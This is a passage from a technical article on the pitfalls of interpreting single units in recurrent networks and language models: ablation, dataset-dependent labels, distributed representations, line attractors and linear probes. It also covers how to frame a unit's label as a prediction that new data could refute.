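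Such backups are hard to find by ablation alone. 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million groups of three, far too many to test. Removing the units with the largest individual effects first, as in the Italian networks, doesn't help if two cells back each other up perfectly, because neither has an effect alone and both end up at the bottom of the ranking. Lakretz and colleagues instead found the ten units from their output weights and their responses to nouns. The ranking used by Hintze and colleagues should also keep exact copies together, because it counts only information that isn't available outside the chosen set.

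Ablation can also miss a cell's role if the test sentences rarely require it. Removing unit 988 had little effect on average across natural sentences, although it brought accuracy close to chance on the sentences built to need it. Similarly, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that removing ten "integrator" units from an LSTM language model hurt its predictions less overall than removing ten random units from the same layer, but more at the last word of a sentence.

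But a large drop can exaggerate a cell's importance. The cell may never be zero at that point, for example if it is a counter that always stays between 5 and 10. The other cells' gates then receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Using the mean instead can cause the same problem, because a cell that takes opposite values for two answers may never take its mean.

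Zero can also be a meaningful value. When Lakretz and colleagues removed up to ten units from the Italian networks, accuracy for plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell to around 10 per cent, far below the roughly 50 per cent expected if the networks had lost the number and were guessing. The networks had a default preference for singular verbs, which the plural signal normally overrode. The gap between 50 and 10 per cent therefore reflects this default rather than a further loss of information.

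It helps to compare the result with the effect of removing random cells, especially ones that are normally about as active as the cell under test. Researchers can also replace the cell's value with one recorded in a different episode. For example, they could take unit 776's value from "the boys near the car" and insert it at the same word in "the boy near the car". The unit takes this value in normal use, and the swap should cause a specific mistake by making the network more likely to choose a plural verb. But unit 988 would still mark the subject as singular, and the two units probably never conflict this way in normal use, so it would be better to swap both units' values together.

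## When is the meaning given to a single cell wrong?

A memory cell can match a label far better than chance and still be mislabeled. The label may fit only the data examined, and other data would show that the cell tracks something else. Or the network may spread a quantity over many cells, so that the labeled cell carries only part of it, mixed with other information. Tests against chance don't detect either mistake, because the match is real in both cases.

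### Labels that fit only one collection of data

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed to have three different meanings, depending on the dataset. BERT is a transformer language model and has no memory cells, but the paper interprets its neurons with a method also used for cells, reading the inputs that produce the highest values. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of a particular song. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

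Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers picked 25 neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random mixtures, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 neurons. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Sentences in the set | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
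|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top ten for a random mixture | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Ten random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. The random mixtures of neurons produced clear patterns as well as single neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is no reason to think a neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar values on all its neurons. The sentences with the most extreme values on almost any mixture therefore tend to resemble one another. These sentences differ between collections because each collection covers only a narrow part of the language.

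Some relationships between neurons and words did hold across collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. About 1.6 per cent of pairs changed in the same direction in all four collections, compared with 0.06 per cent expected if the collections had nothing in common. Roughly 94 per cent of the relationships found in one collection therefore failed in at least one other.

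A step filter scores the whole trace, not just its highest values, so the researcher is less likely to mistake a few similar examples for a general pattern. But it can't separate two things that always occur together in the recording. Suppose a drone flies only in corridors, where it turns left exactly when there is a wall on its right. A cell that responds to the wall will match "turning left" on every held-out flight in those corridors. To expose the mistake, the researcher needs flights over open ground, where the drone turns left with no wall nearby. One of the experts who used DRLViz met the same problem on a small scale, when further episodes showed that an element they had linked to green armour responded to any armour.

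The random mixtures would also be a useful control for a filter. A researcher could run the filter on a few hundred random weighted sums of the cells and count how many pass. LSTM cells should pass more often than mixtures if their separate gates encourage each cell to store something distinct. If the mixtures pass just as often, the layer contains the information, but there is no reason to single out any cell.

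### The right input and the wrong purpose

A researcher can correctly identify what an agent responds to and still misunderstand why. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) showed this with agents that play seven Atari games. Its results concern how the agents use the screen, not single memory cells, but the same mistake is easy to make when labelling a cell.

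They rounded each agent's memory and observations to a limited set of codes and mapped which memory state follows which. The next state depends on the screen image at only a few "decision points" and is otherwise determined by the current state alone.

In Pong, the simplified map had one decision point, which the agent reached once per round. Integrated gradients, the method that Kratzert and colleagues applied to their snow cell, showed that the choice depended mostly on the ball and the tips of the paddles. The choice merely reflected the ball's starting place, which differs slightly between odd and even rounds, but it could easily be mistaken for the agent judging the ball's position in order to aim. When the researchers removed all the options but one, the agent still scored the maximum of 21.

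In all seven games, Danesh and colleagues could remove every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of moves that did not depend on the screen. They conclude that human intuition about the role of important inputs can be "highly misleading".

A memory cell that distinguished odd from even rounds of Pong would pass a step filter, and changing its value might well change the agent's next moves. Calling it an aiming cell would still be wrong, because the agent wins whatever the cell's value. An ablation should therefore measure the score as well as the actions.

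A fixed sequence of moves could work because the games were deterministic, meaning that the same moves always led to the same result. The finding does not carry over to every task. In Lunar Lander, where the starting conditions vary, the same procedure removed only 11 of one agent's 195 decision points. In a pole-balancing task, the two decision points that remained depended mainly on the pole's speed and angle, as one would expect.

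### When readable units stand in for a whole network

Researchers tend to publish the cells they can read, and readers may take those cells as an explanation of the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this involves several assumptions that researchers rarely test: that the picture is typical of the unit, that the unit is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that its behaviour is typical of the other units. The last assumption looks especially doubtful for LSTMs, since most of their cells are not readable.

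The evidence Leavitt and Morcos review is mixed. Some studies measure a unit's "class selectivity", or how much its response differs between classes of input. Ablating highly selective units often did no more damage than ablating units with no clear preference. In language networks, however, ablating units that were selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos also cite Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion of the sentiment neuron, although that changed only a separate classifier.

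They also point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that trained with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit at all. In separate work, they therefore penalized class selectivity during training. The resulting networks were much less selective but performed about as well, and some performed better.

This suggests that selective units can be a by-product of training. A network can still use the selective units it has, as the two number units described earlier show. But those units explain how the network remembers one grammatical feature, not how it predicts words in general.

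### What survived of the "hallucination neurons"

A recent dispute about large language models shows that a claim about a few units can be partly right. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons both predicts and influences hallucination, where a model gives an answer that the facts don't support. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two related four-billion-parameter models and added five checks.

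They asked each model every question ten times and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activity of 348,160 neurons. An L1 penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights became the candidates. In Gemma 3 4B, this left four to ten candidates for each of three sets of questions.

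The weakness of this procedure is that an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several similar neurons and discard the rest, more or less arbitrarily. An L2 penalty instead spreads the weight over all of them. Several of the checks look for signs of such an arbitrary choice:

| Check | Cause for concern | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare chosen neurons with unchosen ones | More than about 30% correlate above 0.7 with an unchosen neuron | 19 of 22 do |
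| Repeat the search on resampled data | Average overlap divided by union below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Replace the L1 penalty with L2 | Fewer than half of the neurons remain at the top | 0 to 25% remain |
| Switch off random neurons in the same layers | They have the same effect | The effect differs slightly |
| Repeat the search on other questions and models | Almost no neurons in common | Some pairs share neurons, but none appears for all three question sets |

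The classifier could still detect hallucinations. It ranked a wrong answer above a correct one 81 per cent of the time on general trivia and 97 per cent on biomedical questions, but only 63 per cent on questions from web searches (guessing would give 50 per cent).

Cavus and colleagues also report a small causal effect. Switching off nine neurons reduced correct answers to trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a statistically significant drop. But switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2 per cent, so only one percentage point of the drop was specific to the chosen neurons, and the significance test did not compare the chosen neurons with the random ones. The drop is also puzzling, because switching off neurons that produce false answers should make more answers correct. The researchers acknowledge that general damage to the model could explain the effect, but they did not test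 for it.

The results contradict the claim that the model stores the information in these particular neurons. The searches on web questions and biomedical questions found no neurons in common, yet the classifier from the first search still ranked biomedical answers correctly 81 per cent of the time. Many other neurons evidently carry much the same signal.

A step filter that reports only the best cell could make the same mistake. To check, a researcher can resample whole episodes, rerun the filter and see whether the same cell ranks first. The best cell's correlations with the other cells in the layer are also worth reporting, since they take almost no time to compute.

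### A quantity spread over two cells

Similar neurons are a mild form of a more general problem. A network can store a quantity exactly in a combination of cells, even if no single cell matches it well. For example, cell A might hold the sum of a drone's turn and its speed relative to the average, while cell B holds the difference.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
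| Speed | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell A (turn + speed) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell B (turn − speed) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A left turn moves the state diagonally up and to the right on a graph with cell A on the horizontal axis and cell B on the vertical axis. A change in speed moves it along the other diagonal. Each cell's value therefore changes with both, so speed adds noise when either cell is used to detect turns.

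Both cells have a correlation of only 0.52 with turning left. At any threshold, each cell's intersection over union with turning left is at most 0.6, so a step filter with a cut-off of 0.8 rejects them. The average of the two cells matches turning left perfectly. If the researcher also has a label for speed, they will probably name cell A a speed cell, because its correlation with speed is 0.85. That name is partly right, but it omits the cell's role in storing the turn.

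With more cells, the individual matches can be weaker still. Suppose N cells each contain the quantity plus equally strong noise, and the noise is independent between cells. If each cell has a correlation of r with the quantity, then:

```
correlation of the average = √( N·r² / (1 + (N − 1)·r²) )
```

If 50 cells each have a correlation of r = 0.3, their average has a correlation of 0.91. None of the 50 would stand out in a search, because the best of several hundred unrelated cells can easily reach 0.3 by chance.

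### Sentiment along a line

Trained networks can store a quantity across many units instead of in a single cell. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. The traces of individual hidden units looked uninterpretable, but two or three principal components of all the units together accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation over 1,000 reviews. In untrained networks, the variation was spread over many more components.

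In the plane of the first two components, the state started near the middle of a line and moved towards one end for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" moved it in opposite directions, while neutral words had little effect. Its position along the line was therefore a running total of the evidence about the review's sentiment.

A running total needs a state that doesn't change when no evidence arrives. The researchers therefore searched for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives no input. They found about 500, which lay roughly along a curve, an arrangement called a line attractor. The curve pointed in the direction that the output layer uses to separate positive from negative reviews.

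Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly, and each step multiplies a small displacement in certain directions by a fixed factor λ. The displacement has a time constant of −1/ln λ, the same formula as for a leaky memory cell. Unlike a forget gate, which belongs to one cell, λ belongs to a direction across all the units. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average review, about 175 words long, the slowest direction would retain about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17 per cent.

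An LSTM with a line attractor can still have an interpretable cell. If the line ran almost parallel to one cell's axis, that cell would resemble the sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues. But the line's direction could also involve dozens of cells, all correlated with sentiment to some degree. A filter might then keep many of them, and it would be wrong to call any one of them *the* sentiment cell.

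An agent in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) may be an example. It judged the direction of moving dots, as the monkeys did in the experiments on decision neurons, and about 73 per cent of its LSTM units showed signs of accumulating evidence. With so many units doing the same thing, we would learn little about how the agent decides by picking out the best one.

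### Reading the whole state

One alternative to interpreting a single cell is to read all the cells at once. In *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task* (Stepanik, 2023), a network with 50 units learned to predict a computer opponent's next move in a game like rock-paper-scissors. The opponent played at one of three levels. At level 0 it chose moves with fixed probabilities, at level 1 the best response to a level-0 player, and at level 2 the best response to a level-1 player. Excluding rounds in which the opponent was set to move at random, the network predicted the opponent's move correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

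Stepanik plotted the 50 activations and saw none that corresponded to the opponent's level. But after a few rounds, a small classifier given all 50 identified the level in over 99 per cent of test cases. When the level changed halfway through a sequence, the classifier soon detected the new one.

The contrast probably overstates how unreadable the single units were. Scoring every unit against the level might have revealed partial matches that were hard to see in the plots. The classifier also had its own hidden layer, so it could have worked out the level from recent moves stored in the LSTM's state, even if the LSTM didn't represent the level itself. Training the same classifier on the recent moves alone would help to settle this.

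This doubt applies less to a linear probe, which can only add up weighted values. Conrad and colleagues fitted such probes to the 64 hidden values of their drone's LSTM, using 250 simulated flights, and tested them on 250 others. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average would score about 0.

| Quantity | Score |
|---|---|
| Next steering command | 0.91 |
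| Drone's current position | 0.80–0.86 |
| Current distance to the nearest aircraft | 0.72 |
| Position and nearest distance 10 steps earlier | 0.72–0.84 |
| The same quantities 30 steps earlier | 0.55–0.64 |
| Nearest distance 10 and 30 steps later | 0.70 and 0.69 |

The high score for the steering command is expected, since the network computes the command from these same values. The scores for quantities ten steps back are limited evidence of memory. Ten steps last one second, in which the drone moves 1.5 metres within an area 20 metres wide, so its earlier position can be estimated quite well from its current one. The scores 30 steps back are better evidence, because the drone can move up to 4.5 metres in that time.

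Probes can also test competing ideas about how a network works out its answer, which is hard to do with single cells. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) studies a GRU with 15 units that reads arithmetic expressions from left to right and outputs the result. The network might keep a running total of the whole expression or solve each bracket separately. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the running total after the 3 is 6, while the result within the current bracket is −1.

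The researchers trained one linear probe to predict the running totals and another to predict the bracket results. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the first probe's output correlated with its target at 0.95 and the second's at only 0.52. The network therefore seems to keep something close to a running total, although the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right.

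### The price of a probe

The same GRU contained two units that changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting. Hupkes and colleagues noticed that one was clearly connected to the output while the other was hardly involved. A probe can also find information that the network barely uses.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read the task's variables from the internal states of a recurrent model that solves puzzles such as mazes. But removing the directions the probes found did about as little damage as removing random directions, and much less than intervening on a whole state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contained objects, but those parts no longer influenced the answer.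 In the middle layers, the corresponding parts did influence the answer, although probes could read the count only weakly.

A probe can also pick up a different quantity from the one intended. Zhang and An trained probes on their robots' stored camera frames to predict how many repetitions of a task the robot had completed. While the robot paused, completing no repetitions, the prediction still rose by 0.94 repetitions in one task and 0.53 in another. Repetitions and elapsed time had increased together in the training data, so the probes partly read elapsed time. Reveron-Fonseca found that a probe could read the step number fairly well even from an untrained LSTM, so a good score doesn't require training the network.

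A failed probe is hard to interpret too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be there in a form that a linear model can't recover. Suppose a network represents a behaviour with two cells that are both on or both off when the behaviour occurs, and differ otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, each cell is uncorrelated with the behaviour, and so is every weighted sum of the two. A probe with a hidden layer could find the rule, but then it would again be unclear whether the network or the probe did the computation.

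Fitting the probe also requires enough data, because a linear probe on 64 cells has 65 parameters and can fit almost any label if the recording is short or its signals change slowly.

Searching single cells avoids much of this. The researcher needs no trained probe, can score every cell from one recording, and can see in the trace where a match fails. The researcher can also easily fix one cell's value and watch what happens, and some cells, including the number units, have passed that test. In the Sokoban agent, the channels that researchers chose by inspection controlled the agent's moves better than probes did.

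It makes sense to search single cells first, then use a probe to measure how much they miss. If the best cell scores 0.85 on new episodes and the probe scores 0.87, the cell may be an adequate summary. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, the cell captures at best part of the information the probe uses.

### Turning a name into a prediction

A name such as "left-turn cell" is too vague to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos recommend replacing such descriptions with claims that an experiment could refute, and they work through a series of increasingly strong examples. Applied to a memory cell in a drone, the series might look like this:

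| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Cell 12 is fundamental to steering | Nothing, because "fundamental" has no exact meaning |
| Some cells in the layer follow left turns | Finding none, though chance alone may supply a few |
| The drone needs cell 12 to steer well | Steering that is just as good without the cell |
| The drone relies on cell 12 for left turns more than on any mixture of cells | Equal damage to right turns, or greater damage from removing a mixture |

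The last claim is the most useful because it compares cell 12 with a specific alternative, the mixture of cells that best matches left turns. If removing that mixture does much more damage than removing cell 12, the information is probably spread across several cells.

The researcher should also turn the match into a numerical prediction before looking at new data. For example, the prediction could be that cell 12 will rise above 0.5 within two steps of the start of at least 90 per cent of left turns and fewer than 5 per cent of right turns. The test flights should come from a different environment, because flights in the same corridors would repeat the same coincidences.

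Counterexamples are most informative when the researcher looks for them deliberately, by listing the steps where the cell is on without a left turn and the left turns during which it stays off, then replaying both groups to see what they have in common. Sampling steps from the whole range of the cell's values also helps, because the steps with the highest values can share a pattern that the rest do not. If the drone never turns left without a wall on its right, the researcher has to build a situation in which it does. If the counterexamples suggest a better label, the researcher has to test it as a new hypothesis on new episodes.

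The published result should include the cells that did not match. A reader learns far more from "Three of 512 cells passed, the median correlation was 0.04, and 2 of 512 random mixtures passed too" than from a picture of the best cell. The result should also list the interpretations that failed, the episodes that ruled them out, and the number of labels tried.
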